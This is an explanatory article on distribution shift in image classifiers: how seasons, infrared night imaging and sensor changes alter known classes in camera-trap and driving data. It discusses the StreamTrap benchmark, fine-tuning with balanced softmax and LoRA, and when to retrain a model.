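# How season, light and sensors change the look of known classes in wildlife monitoring and driving data

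## What it means for a known class to change its appearance

Image-recognition models learn what a class of object looks like from labelled pictures taken at a particular place and time, such as those from a line of forest cameras between May and September, or from one car driving around a city in daylight. Under the same conditions, a modern neural network tells a hare from a fox, or a pedestrian from a lamp post, with few errors. In winter, snow falls and the mountain hare turns white. The camera switches to infrared after sunset, or a technician replaces it with a newer model. The animal is still labelled a hare, but its pictures have changed, and a model that has finished training keeps applying what it learned from the old ones.

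Known classes often change their appearance in wildlife monitoring and autonomous driving. Ecologists survey wildlife with camera traps, which fire when an animal passes and stay outdoors through every season. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, 2026) notes that a single study can produce millions of images a year, far too many for people to label by hand. Cars with cameras and other sensors drive at noon, at dusk and in fog. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) names both fields as settings in which classes that a model has already learned come back under different noise, lighting or weather.

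### From an image to a class

A neural network receives a digital photograph as a grid of brightness values. Each layer combines the values it receives into weighted sums, and near the end the network has reduced the picture to a list of numbers, called features, which together form the picture's representation. In the five pretrained models that Markoff and colleagues compared, the list contains between 768 and 1,536 numbers. These can be treated as coordinates, so that each picture is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Training adjusts the weights until pictures of the same class lie close together, apart from pictures of other classes.

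The last step assigns the point to a class. *Exemplar-free Continual Representation Learning via Learnable Drift Compensation* (Gomez-Villa, Goswami and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple method called the nearest-class-mean rule, which averages the features of all training pictures of each class and gives a new picture the class whose average is nearest. More commonly, the network computes one score per class from the features and picks the class with the highest score. Either rule divides the feature space into regions, one or more for each class. The borders between these regions are called decision boundaries, and they stay fixed after training.

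In a toy case, a classifier separates foxes from hares using a single feature. Values for fox pictures centre on 0 and those for summer hares on 4, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The boundary lies halfway, at 2. About 2% of summer hares fall on the fox side, because their values are at least two standard deviations below the hare average. In winter the hares turn white and their values centre on 1.5. The average hare is now on the fox side, and the classifier labels about 69% of hares as foxes, while its error rate on foxes stays the same.

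If the boundary is moved to 0.75, halfway between 0 and 1.5, the classifier still misreads about 23% of winter hares, and its error rate on foxes rises from 2% to 23%, because the two animals now overlap in this feature. With further training, the classifier might learn to use other features that separate them, such as ear length, provided the picture still contains the difference. Some pictures do not, since an infrared image has no colour and a sensor facing the low sun may record a white patch whatever stands in front of it. Such a loss of signal is a different problem from a changed appearance, because neither moving the boundary nor further training can recover what the sensor never recorded.

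Some movements in feature space do no harm. If winter had pushed the hares from 4 up to 6.5, the same distance in the other direction, almost none of them would cross the boundary. With many features, a class can also move parallel to the boundary. For a network that scores classes linearly, the hare score minus the fox score is w·z + b, where z is the list of features and w and b are fixed weights. If winter adds a displacement δ to z, this difference changes by w·δ, which is zero when δ is at right angles to w. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a model to tell species apart on 214 million images of organisms. They found that differences within a species lay largely at right angles to differences between species, and more so with more training data. They looked at life stages and sexes, so it is a guess that changes caused by snow or infrared light would follow the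 same pattern.

A change in a class's appearance matters when it makes the class look more like another one. Markoff and colleagues ran pretrained models on camera-trap pictures of 60 species and used an algorithm to group the features without labels. Least weasels, which are brown in summer and white in winter, fell into about two clusters instead of one. Raccoons also split, partly between infrared and colour pictures. But each cluster contained almost only one species, so a person who labelled whole clusters would still have named the animals correctly. Wolves and black-backed jackals, by contrast, shared clusters. Confusion between species was particularly high in infrared pictures, where little more than silhouette and relative size remained to tell such animals apart.

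### Appearance and frequency

Write x for a picture, or for its features, and y for its class. The joint distribution P(x,y) gives the probability of meeting a particular picture together with a particular class, and it splits into two factors:

P(x,y) = P(x|y) P(y)

The factor P(y) is how often each class occurs, and P(x|y) is how members of a class look to the sensor. When hares turn white, P(x|hare) changes, which is an appearance shift. When hares have a good breeding year and make up more of the pictures, P(hare) changes, which is a class-frequency shift. Other names for these two shifts are common. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) uses "conditional shift" and "target shift". *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues, 2024), a study of lake plankton, uses "compositional"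 and "distributional".

Ashrafee and colleagues define the first kind for a model that learns a sequence of tasks. Let D_j(c) be the distribution of class c in an earlier task j, and D_i(c) its distribution when the class returns in a later task i. The class has drifted when

D_i(c) ≠ D_j(c)

This does not depend on how often c occurs, because D(c) is P(x|y) for y = c at a given time. In their example, a model learns to separate kittens from adult dogs. The kittens then grow up and puppies replace the adult dogs, so the old boundary no longer fits even though the labels "cat" and "dog" stay the same.

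No two weeks of outdoor footage have identical distributions, so the definition, taken literally, is very easy to satisfy and needs a measure of size. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) propose several in *Characterizing Concept Drift*. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, its duration is the time in between, and its rate is how fast the distribution changes at a given moment. They leave the choice of distance open and use the Hellinger distance in their case study, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. This distance is 0.74 for the hares that move from 4 to 1.5, but also for hares that move from 4 to 6.5, which the classifier handles better than before. A large measured drift is therefore little guide to accuracy until somebody checks where the class moved.

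The joint distribution can also be factorised as P(y|x) P(x), and *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) presents both factorisations. Much of the older vocabulary is based on this second one. "Real" concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each class given an input. "Virtual" drift, or covariate shift, is a change in P(x) alone. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates virtual drift with a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow produce unfamiliar images, but what counts as a car stays the same.

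By that reasoning, a white hare is also virtual drift, yet P(y|x) changes in the toy example. With foxes and hares equally common, an animal with feature value 1.5 has a 12% probability of being a hare in summer and 75% in winter. The two accounts differ over what x stands for. If x is the full picture, a careful expert would give it the same label in any month, so P(y|x) does not change. If x is a short list of features, different pictures can have the same feature values, and the likely class for those values depends on the season. Zhang and colleagues observe that a change in either P(y) or P(x|y) alters both P(x) and P(y|x), which is a good reason to sort cases by P(y) and P(x|y) instead. Definitions of "concept drift" also vary. Gama, Zliobaite and colleagues, in *A survey on concept drift adaptation*, use the term primarily for a changing relation between input and target, while Webb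 and colleagues use it for any change in P(x,y).

The distinction between a change in class frequencies and a change in appearance matters most when repairing a classifier. Suppose hares rise from half of the animals to 80% but look the same. In the toy example, the boundary that minimises errors lies at 2 + ¼ ln(P(fox)/P(hare)), so it moves from 2 to about 1.65, and the features need no change. Zhang and colleagues point out that methods exist to estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled data and reweight the old training examples to match. Appearance shift is harder to repair. Unlabelled winter pictures would form two overlapping clusters of feature values, one around 0 and one around 1.5. If the clusters are equally large, we cannot tell from the feature values alone whether the hares are at 1.5 or whether wet foxes have moved there and hares have moved to 0. According to Zhang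 and colleagues, the new P(x|y) is in general not identifiable without further constraints, though it is for some restricted forms of change. In practice, somebody usually has to label some winter hares.

### Two things that go by the name of drift

So far, we have considered new pictures passing through a fixed network. This is representation-level drift in the sense of Ashrafee and colleagues, in which a known class keeps its label but its new inputs land in a different region of the feature space. Other researchers use nearly the same words for what happens when the network changes and the pictures stay the same. Any further training alters the weights, so an old summer photograph of a hare gets new feature coordinates even though the image is unchanged.

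This is a problem for systems that store class averages. *Semantic Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2020) defines "semantic drift" as the difference between the true average of a class after later training and the stored estimate of it. To measure how much outdated averages reduce accuracy, Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained a network on 100 classes of small images in ten steps, then tested it on the classes from the first steps. Accuracy dropped badly with the stored averages, but recomputing them from the old training pictures restored much of it. The features therefore still separated the old classes, but the stored averages were out of date. Gomez-Villa and colleagues also propose a method that needs no old pictures. It uses current pictures to learn a mapping from the old feature space to the new one, then applies that mapping to the stored averages.

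Neuroscientists have a stricter term, "representational drift", for the slow change in how neurons respond to a familiar stimulus while behaviour remains stable. Van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, apply the term to artificial networks only when performance on the task does not change; otherwise they call the change learning or forgetting. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, produced drift in an image classifier. They trained the network on a series of tasks while mixing in stored examples of earlier ones (a replay buffer), and after each task they ran the same held-out pictures from the first task through it. Accuracy on the first task stayed high while the representations moved further from where they started with every new task. When they added a penalty that held the old representations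 in place, the network learned the later tasks less well. Some drift seems to be a normal consequence of learning, at least under the methods they tried.

A remedy for one kind of drift does not fix the other. Ashrafee and colleagues note that a mapping that corrects old averages for a retrained network does not deal with a known class whose appearance has changed. A wildlife model that is retrained every month will have both kinds of drift at once, because winter pictures look different and training on them also changes how the network represents summer pictures. Running new pictures through a frozen old copy of the network isolates the change in appearance, while running a fixed set of old pictures through each new version isolates the change in the network.

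### Season, light and sensor

Seasons change both the animal and its surroundings, as coats change colour, snow covers the ground, and leaves grow and fall. The surroundings matter because a network may have learned to rely on them. Barboza and colleagues repeat the well-known example of a cow classifier that depends on green pasture and fails on a beach. Light changes the image but not the object, through darkness, glare, long shadows or the switch from colour to infrared. The sensor can also change, when an operator installs another camera, a lens gets dirty, or a carmaker fits different instruments.

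Changes in season, light and sensors rarely affect appearance alone. In winter, some hares turn white, but hibernating species also disappear from the pictures. Streets at night are darker and have fewer pedestrians. A difference in accuracy between summer and winter, or between day and night, therefore probably reflects both an appearance shift and a class-frequency shift, and perhaps a loss of signal too.

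How to respond to a change in appearance depends on how it unfolds over time. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes sudden drift; gradual drift, in which the old and new forms coexist while the new one takes over; and incremental drift, which passes through intermediate forms. An autumn moult has elements of both slower patterns, with white hares next to brown ones and patchy ones in between. The same paper lists recurrent drift as a fourth type, but recurrence is separate from speed, because a distribution can return through any kind of transition (*Evaluation for Regression Analyses on Evolving Data Streams*, 2025). A change can therefore be sudden or slow, and permanent or recurrent, which gives four combinations.

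| | The old condition returns | The change is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | A camera switches to infrared at night; a car enters a tunnel | An operator replaces the camera |
| **Gradual** | Hares moult in autumn and again in spring | A lens coating wears away; shrubs grow up around a site |

Old examples are worth keeping when a condition recurs. Summer examples discarded in December will be needed again in May, whereas examples from a camera that is gone for good may only get in the way. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, also ask whether the set of conditions is finite. A fixed camera that has run for a full year has recorded most of the conditions at its site, though not an exceptional winter. A car fleet that keeps getting new sensors and entering new cities may never cover most of its conditions.

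These changes in appearance affect how to test a model fairly. Webb and colleagues describe a data stream as time-stamped data, where a model learns from data before some moment and then has to work on data after it. A random split of a year's pictures puts January hares in both the training set and the test set, so even an excellent score doesn't measure how well a model would work on winter pictures if it had never trained on any.

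### Measuring the loss

Plain accuracy, the share of pictures that receive the right class, can change because classes look different or because their frequencies change. Suppose a classifier's recall, the share of each class it recognises, is 95% for foxes and 80% for hares. With equal numbers of foxes and hares, accuracy is 87.5%. If the mix becomes 20% foxes and 80% hares, accuracy falls to 83%, although the animals look the same as before and recall is unchanged for both species. If the hares then turn white and their recall drops to 50%, accuracy on the same mix falls to 59%.

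The share of the total 28.5-point fall that is due to appearance depends on the order in which the two changes are counted. In the order just given, frequency accounts for 4.5 points and appearance for 24. If the hares had turned white first and multiplied afterwards, appearance would account for 15 points and frequency for 13.5. Both splits are correct, so recall for each class is more informative than a single figure for appearance.

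Balanced accuracy averages those recalls, giving each class equal weight. In the example, it stays at 87.5% when the mix changes and falls to 72.5% once the hares are white, so it responds only to the change in appearance. *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation* (2018) shows theoretically that, for criteria that leave out class frequencies, such as the balanced error rate, the best classifier remains the best when only the frequencies change. But balanced accuracy is noisy when a class has few images. With ten lynx pictures in the test set, one mistake moves lynx recall by ten points. A species that vanishes in winter also has no winter recall, so the two seasons' averages cover different classes.

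Work on driving datasets mostly uses detectors, which draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the annotated box enough. Accepting less confident detections raises recall, the share of objects found. It also adds false alarms, which tends to lower precision, the share of detections that are correct. Average precision summarises this trade-off for one class as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision is the average over all classes.

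Mean average precision weights all classes equally, but it still depends on how often each class appears. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 pedestrians by day and raises 10 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. At night, when there are only 20 pedestrians, it finds 16, which is still 80%, and again raises 10 false alarms. Its precision drops to 62%, so mean average precision can fall after dark partly because fewer people are out.

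## Wildlife cameras at 546 fixed sites, followed month by month

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark for testing whether a model keeps working at the same site over time. Researchers usually test whether a camera-trap model trained at some sites also works at others, but an ecologist who runs one camera for three years needs to know whether a model that worked in March will still work in April. StreamTrap covers 546 cameras, each with at least six months of pictures from one site. The view at each site stays roughly the same, while the weather, the vegetation and the mix of animals change.

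### From raw pictures to a monthly test

The pictures come from 17 datasets in LILA BC, a public collection of labelled wildlife images. Of the 546 cameras, 188 were in the Serengeti, 139 came from a single New Zealand dataset, and 82 were in North America. None were in Europe or Asia. Snow and white winter coats therefore probably have little effect on the averages.

A program called MegaDetector first searched each picture for animals. The researchers cut out every animal it found, with a small margin, so the classifier receives only the animal and a little of its surroundings. They discarded pictures in which MegaDetector found no animals. About 42% of the pictures were empty, because a camera can fire after the animal has left or when something else moves. Animals that MegaDetector missed are not in the test, so the benchmark probably contains too few of the darkest and foggiest pictures.

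Jeon and colleagues then divided each camera's pictures into 30-day intervals and merged intervals with fewer than 200 pictures into longer ones. They split the pictures in each interval into a training set and a test set. Cameras often take three to ten frames of the same animal within seconds. Each of these bursts goes entirely into one set, because near-copies of training pictures would make the test too easy.

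After each interval, a model trains on the labelled training pictures from all intervals so far, then classifies the test pictures from the next one. Ecologists archive old pictures anyway, so the model may use them all and needs no replay buffer. Its score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the test intervals. Two rules make the task easier than fieldwork. The model chooses only among the species that ecologists expect at the site, and the test for each interval leaves out any species with fewer than ten pictures in it.

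A class-frequency shift leaves the balanced accuracy of a fixed model unchanged, but it can still harm a model through training, because four months of zebra images make the model more likely to predict that class.

### BioCLIP 2 without local training

The starting point is BioCLIP 2, the species model of Gu and colleagues. It turns a picture x into features f(x), and a second network turns the name of each species c into a list of numbers w_c of the same length. To classify a picture, the model computes w_c·f(x) for each candidate species and picks the species with the largest value. This zero-shot method requires a list of names but no pictures from the site.

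Across all 546 sites, its balanced accuracy averages 84.3%, compared with 72.3% for CLIP, a general-purpose model of the same type. Jeon and colleagues found that its accuracy exceeds 90% at 161 sites, where an ecologist might well use the model without changes, but is between 50% and 80% at another 162.

These figures depend heavily on the list of names the model chooses from. At ten randomly chosen sites, zero-shot accuracy was 82.5% with the local list and 37.8% with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. The accuracy of a model trained on local pictures fell much less, from 83.7% to 76.7%. Ecologists who do not know which species live at a site therefore have more to gain from local training than the main results suggest.

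It would help to know in advance which sites need it. One possible signal is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top choice, averaged over a site's unlabelled pictures. Sites with higher confidence tend to have higher accuracy. Jeon and colleagues call this relation weak, although the correlation on their project page, 0.907, is strong by ordinary standards. Many sites still deviate from the pattern, so an ecologist would probably want to label a few hundred pictures before trusting it.

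### Fine-tuning on past months can reduce accuracy

When a pretrained model does poorly at a site, the obvious response is to fine-tune it on labeled pictures from that site. The researchers tried this at 20 sites, chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracies. In plain fine-tuning, they updated all the network's weights with the standard training loss, using all past pictures at every step.

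| Method | Training pictures from the site | Average balanced accuracy at 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, zero-shot | None | 75.8% |
| Plain fine-tuning | All past intervals | 53.2% |
| Improved recipe | All past intervals | 82.2% |
| Improved recipe | All intervals, past and future | 90.4% |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, although it used labels for everything the camera had recorded so far. At one New Zealand site, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%. The improved recipe reached 76.6% there with the same training pictures.

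Jeon and colleagues' project page lists different averages for 20 sites: 81.9% for zero-shot, 67.9% for plain fine-tuning, 84.8% for the improved recipe and 88.8% for training on all intervals. The ranking is the same, but plain fine-tuning lowers accuracy by 14 points instead of 22.6, so the order of the methods is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. By the figures in the table, the 20 sites are also harder than the average site, since zero-shot accuracy over the whole benchmark is 84.3%.

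The improved recipe still does worse than zero-shot at 5 of the 20 sites. At one of them, BioCLIP 2 scored 86.1% without any local pictures and 79.4% with the recipe, which uses months of labelled pictures from the site.

### Time is only part of the cause

One explanation for the failure of plain fine-tuning is that next month differs from the months before. To check this, the researchers removed the time order by fine-tuning a model on the training pictures from every interval and testing it on held-out pictures from the same intervals. The model had therefore already seen the site in every month it was tested on.

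Plain fine-tuning still did worse than zero-shot at 214 of the 546 sites. The more likely cause is that some species have far more pictures than others, since a camera records whatever walks past. Change from month to month cannot explain the result. At an average site, the two most common species make up about 71% of the pictures, or roughly 4,500, while the two rarest have about 49 between them. A model trained with the usual loss function can do well in training by getting the common species right and mostly ignoring the rest, but this greatly lowers its balanced accuracy.

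In the table, the improved recipe gives 90.4% when trained on all intervals and 82.2% when trained only on past intervals. The 8.2-point gap includes the effect of changes that are missing from the past data. But a model trained only on the past also has fewer pictures, especially in the first few months, when it may have only a few hundred. Some of the gap would therefore remain at a site where nothing changed, so the effect of change over time is probably smaller than 8.2 points.

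### How the improved recipe works

The recipe changes both the loss and the set of weights that training may alter. Its loss, the balanced softmax, corrects for unequal numbers of pictures. Let η_c be the network's score for class c, and n_c the number of training pictures of that class. For a picture x of class y, the loss is

L(x,y) = −log [ n_y exp(η_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(η_c) ]

The standard loss is the same expression without the factors n. Suppose a site has 900 fox pictures and 100 hare pictures, and the network gives both species the same score for a picture of a hare. Under the standard loss, the hare has a probability of 50% and the loss is 0.69. Under the balanced softmax, its probability is 10% and the loss is 2.30, so training raises the hare's score more strongly. In effect, the balanced softmax adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the fox's score relative to the hare's during training. The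 network must learn scores that separate the animals despite this addition, which is removed when the network is used.

In the notation of the first section, the loss removes P(y) from the scores and leaves a classifier suited to equal class frequencies, which is what balanced accuracy measures best. An ecologist who wanted the most correct labels overall, at a site where foxes really are nine times as common, might prefer to put the frequencies back in.

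The second part of the method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which limits how far training can move the network from its pretrained state. Each layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W. Plain fine-tuning can change every entry of W, whereas LoRA leaves W fixed and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that means learning 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The researchers applied LoRA to the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the picture.

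The balanced loss and LoRA work only in combination, at least in a test on 20 sites with pictures from all intervals. Plain fine-tuning reached 85.9%, the balanced loss alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and both together 90.3%. A plausible reason is that the balanced loss gives a few dozen pictures of rare species a large influence on training, and a network that can change all its weights may memorise them. LoRA would make this harder by restricting how the weights can change.

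With training on all intervals, the recipe beats zero-shot at 474 sites, and plain fine-tuning does so at 332. The project page lists these counts beside the models trained only on the past, but they belong to the models trained on all intervals. At most of the remaining 72 sites, the recipe falls short by less than five points. At six, it falls short by more than ten, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between training and test pictures, such as mostly daytime pictures in training and mostly nighttime pictures in testing. This mismatch is the most direct sign of an appearance shift in the benchmark, and it arose by accident from how they split the pictures.

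Rare species remain a weak point. When the researchers put species with fewer than ten pictures per interval back into the test at ten sites, zero-shot accuracy was 73.1% and the recipe trained on the past reached 73.4%. The version trained on all intervals, otherwise the best, dropped from 88.3% to 66.8%. The researchers suspect it had adapted too closely to the common animals. Extra local training might therefore harm a survey meant to find an endangered species.

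### What the shift measure captures

To describe how much a site changes, Jeon and colleagues define the Temporal Class Distribution Shift, or TCDS. Let p_j^c be the share of class c among a camera's pictures in interval j, and n the number of intervals. Then

TCDS = 1/(n−1) Σ_j Σ_c |p_j^c − p_{j+1}^c|

where j runs from 1 to n−1. For each pair of neighbouring intervals, the formula adds up the changes in the shares of all species, and it then averages over the pairs.

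Suppose three species have shares of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one interval and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) in the next. The shares change by 0.4, 0.4 and 0, so this pair of intervals contributes 0.8. The value ranges from 0, for an unchanged mix, to 2, when the two intervals have no species in common. Half the value is the smallest share of pictures that would have to show a different species to turn one mix into the other, which is 40% here. Two cameras shown as examples have a TCDS of 0.77 and 0.12.

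TCDS measures only shifts in class frequency, so it would be 0 if every hare at a site turned white while the proportions of species stayed the same. Chance also affects it, because a herd that lingers in front of the camera for an afternoon can dominate a whole interval. Since TCDS compares only neighbouring intervals, it cannot show whether the same mix of species returns a year later.

The researchers do not measure the other kind of shift, but they illustrate it with a series of pictures from one camera in which the vegetation and light change over time. The recall of BioCLIP 2 without fine-tuning, given for each species and month, would show this shift, but the published scores are averages over species and intervals.

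There is some evidence from general image collections that the appearance of animals is fairly stable over the years. Pegeot (2025), in *Temporal Dynamics in Visual Data*, sorted the images of each class into five collection periods, trained classifiers on one period and tested them on the others. Accuracy fell, generally more so for periods further apart, even with a strong pretrained model. The losses were largest for human-made objects and smallest for natural classes such as animal species. This is plausible, since products such as phones are redesigned every few years, while a species looks much the same. But a fixed wildlife camera also photographs animals in the dark and half hidden by summer grass, so a small shift between years in a general image collection is little evidence of how large the shift between months is at one site.

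### Correcting a model after training

The model trained on past data still performs worse than the one trained on all intervals. To narrow the gap, the researchers tried three corrections that need no further training.

Score calibration adds a constant γ to the scores of species that were absent or rare in the training pictures. Fine-tuning tends to lower these scores, even for species that BioCLIP 2 originally recognised well, so a migratory animal may score very low when it returns.

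Weight interpolation mixes the fine-tuned network with the original. If θ stands for the pretrained weights and θ′ for the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ(α) = αθ + (1−α)θ′

with α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, all local training disappears, and at α = 0 all of it remains.

Interval model selection keeps the model from every earlier interval and chooses either one of these or the current model for the next interval. This is useful if conditions recur. For example, a model from the end of the last dry season may suit the start of the next dry season better than the latest model, whose most recent training pictures are all from the rainy season.

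At 50 sites, the recipe trained on past data averaged 79.8%. Weight interpolation raised this to 83.2%, calibration to 83.7% and model selection to 86.1%, close to the 87.0% of the model trained on all intervals. The large gain from model selection is consistent with earlier conditions returning with the seasons.

But all three gains are upper limits. The researchers chose γ and α to give the best result, and picked the earlier model with the highest accuracy on the next interval's labelled test pictures. An ecologist would not have those labels when choosing a model. Choosing the best of a dozen models by their test scores also raises the average score even when the models differ only by chance, so part of the gain from model selection may have nothing to do with seasons. A fairer test would use a rule that needs no future labels, such as taking the model from the same month of the previous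 year.

### Whether to update, and when

Every update takes labelling time and computing, and is hard to deliver to some cameras. Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFiT*, point out that many field devices have limited energy and a poor connection, which makes the usual cloud retraining impractical. They study ways for such devices to adapt their models in the field. If a model no longer needed training after its first year, much of this effort would be unnecessary.

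Jeon and colleagues tested this at eight cameras with at least 12 intervals each. They trained a model with the improved recipe up to a certain point, froze it and measured its accuracy on the intervals that followed. Accuracy was 76.2% with no local training, 73.1% after a quarter of the intervals, 77.8% after half, 82.7% after three quarters and 84.9% at the end. They conclude that continued training continues to help.

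The numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the stages do not share a test set. A model frozen after a quarter of the intervals is tested on the remaining three quarters, while one frozen after three quarters is tested only on the last quarter. If the later months were easier, accuracy would rise even if the extra training did not help. At 100% there are no future intervals left to test on, and it is unclear from the appendix what the final figure refers to. Testing every frozen model on the same last few months would give a fairer comparison.

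The dip at 25% may be a seasonal effect. A quarter of a camera's record may cover only one season, and a model trained on a single season could plausibly do worse in the others than one with no local training. With eight cameras and different test months, this is only a possibility. *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?*, the benchmark's 2025 forerunner, used the same 546 cameras and similarly concluded that models generally need to keep adapting, but perhaps less often as time passes.

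If only some updates are worthwhile, the ecologist has to decide which ones to make. The researchers call this the adapt-or-skip problem. At interval j, the ecologist has the previous model and a new batch of unlabelled pictures, and can either label the batch and train on it or keep the old model. The right choice is whichever gives higher accuracy in interval j+1, whose pictures nobody has seen yet.

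They collected such decisions from 80 cameras, with equal numbers of cases where updating and skipping was right. Where skipping was right, the old model was 86.2% accurate and the updated one 65.3%. Where updating was right, the updated model was 89.6% accurate and the old one 64.6%. Training on one more month of correctly labelled pictures could thus lower accuracy by about 21 points or raise it by 25.

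Two simple signals for deciding whether to update the model were right only 47 to 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The first called for an update when the model's average confidence on the new pictures fell below a threshold. The second called for one when the new pictures were far, in feature space, from the nearest class average from earlier intervals. Following these signals gave accuracies of 75.9% and 76.4%, compared with 77.4% for random choices and 87.8% for always choosing correctly.

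These signals fail because both measure whether this month's pictures look unfamiliar, while the value of an update depends on next month. Training on an unusual month is valuable if a new season is starting, but it may only pull the model in the wrong direction if the month is a one-off. The month's unlabelled pictures look alike in either case, so a forecast would need other information, such as the date or the records of earlier years, which neither signal uses. The even split between the two kinds of case is also artificial. At a real site, updating might be right most of the time, and always updating would then do better than it does here.

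### An earlier study of changing backgrounds

A smaller study from Texas, *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection* (Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues, 2020), had already looked in the scenery for signs that a model needed retraining. Its cameras faced solar-powered water fountains at eight sites and ran for a week each in May, June and July every year. The task was only to separate pictures with an animal from empty ones, which made up more than 90% of the labelled set.

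Backgrounds caused errors from the start. The researchers first tried existing models trained on other camera-trap collections, but these reported animals in nearly all the empty pictures. When the researchers digitally removed the fountain from some of these pictures, the models correctly classified them as empty. The researchers then trained their own networks, one for day and one for night.

The system trained on pictures from July 2017 did worse on pictures from 2019. By day, its specificity, the share of empty pictures it recognised as empty, fell by 19.8 points to 77.7%. Its sensitivity, the share of animal pictures it recognised, fell by 5.4 points to 81.4%. At night, specificity fell by only 0.1 points to 95.8%, and sensitivity by 4.2 points to 94.8%.

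These figures are recalls for single classes, so they do not depend on the proportion of empty pictures. The empty scenes looked different because plants had grown, and rocks, buckets and sometimes the fountain itself had moved. The network had learned the old daytime scenes in detail and misclassified the new objects as animals. At night, the infrared flash washed out most of the background, so fewer changes were visible. The comparison spans two years as well as different months, so it mixes seasonal growth with permanent changes to the sites.

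Moallem and colleagues built their retraining trigger on this observation. For each site, they averaged all pictures between sunrise and sunset, so that passing animals and moving shadows largely disappeared and the fixed scene remained. They compared this average picture with those of the days in the training set, in 25 overlapping windows. For two windows x and y, the structural similarity is

s(x,y) = (σ_xy + C) / (σ_x σ_y + C)

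where σ_xy is the covariance of their brightness values, σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations, and C is a small constant. Identical windows score 1. The trigger index is the standard deviation of the 25 scores. After inspecting 602 pairs of average pictures by eye, the researchers set the threshold at 0.1. If the new day exceeds it in comparison with every stored day, the system retrains. A scene that returns to an earlier state therefore causes no new training, which is sensible when vegetation follows the seasons.

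They demonstrated the trigger on two days. The first, from July 2019, differed from all eight stored days, and the old model reached only 67% sensitivity and 60% specificity on it. After retraining, both rose to 100%, probably largely because the system had just added a sample of that day's pictures to its training set, so the model was tested on pictures it had already seen or near copies of them. The second day, from July 2017, matched a stored day, and the model reached 81% sensitivity and 95% specificity without retraining.

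The index can also miss changes that affect the whole scene equally. It is the standard deviation of the scores for the 25 windows, so it is high when only part of the scene has changed. If tall grass altered every window to the same degree, all the scores would be equally low and the index would be close to 0, as it is for two identical pictures. The average score would detect that change.

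## The same species by day, by night and in a different coat

Most camera traps take colour pictures by day and infrared pictures after dark, so the same deer looks very different in pictures taken at noon and at midnight. An animal's appearance can also change over the year. Some hares turn white, stags shed and regrow their antlers, and brown bears are lean in spring and fat in autumn. Jeon and colleagues' monthly scores for their 546 cameras average over all these differences, so other studies are needed to separate their effects.

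### What the infrared flash changes

A camera trap has an infrared heat sensor that triggers the camera when it detects a warm body. At night, a flash lights the scene with infrared light that people can hardly see, and the camera records how much of it each surface reflects. Each pixel then contains only a brightness, so its red, green and blue values are almost equal. Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026), in *SatoyamaCT*, used this to sort their pictures automatically, counting a picture as infrared if its colour channels differed by less than 8 on average, on a scale of 255.

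Coats that contrast by day can look alike at night, because fur may reflect infrared light differently from visible light. Eyes shine because the back of the eye reflects the flash. A slow shutter blurs moving animals, and *WildIng* (2026) lists this blur and poor night lighting among the difficulties of a well-known American image collection. The flash has a limited range, about 15 metres for the cameras in *ShadowWolf* (2025), a study of wolf detection, so a wolf at 40 metres that appears as a small figure by day is probably invisible at night.

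The switch to infrared therefore changes how animals look and also loses information, and training on night pictures can help only with the change in appearance. Experts have trouble with infrared pictures too. Two experts independently labelled 1,000 of the Japanese pictures that Inoshita and colleagues had collected. Their agreement was 0.645 for infrared pictures and 0.720 for the others, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of their 223 disagreements across both kinds of picture, only 33 were about which species it was. The other 85% involved the labels "unknown" or "no animal".

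### Early evidence from Caltech Camera Traps

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) drew attention to how badly camera-trap models can perform at unfamiliar sites. It used pictures from twenty cameras in the American Southwest, part of the Caltech Camera Traps collection. Nine cameras were used only for testing and one for choosing between models. At the other ten, pictures from even days went mostly into training and pictures from odd days into a test set for familiar sites. Because this split put the same seasons in both sets, the design is poorly suited to detecting a seasonal drop in accuracy. The paper gives error rates for familiar and new sites but doesn't separate them by day and night.

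The iWildCam competitions used the same collection. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) counts 292,732 images from 143 locations and estimates that up to 5% of the labels are wrong. If most of the wrong labels are on night images, which seems plausible given how experts disagree, a comparison of day and night errors would partly measure labeling mistakes.

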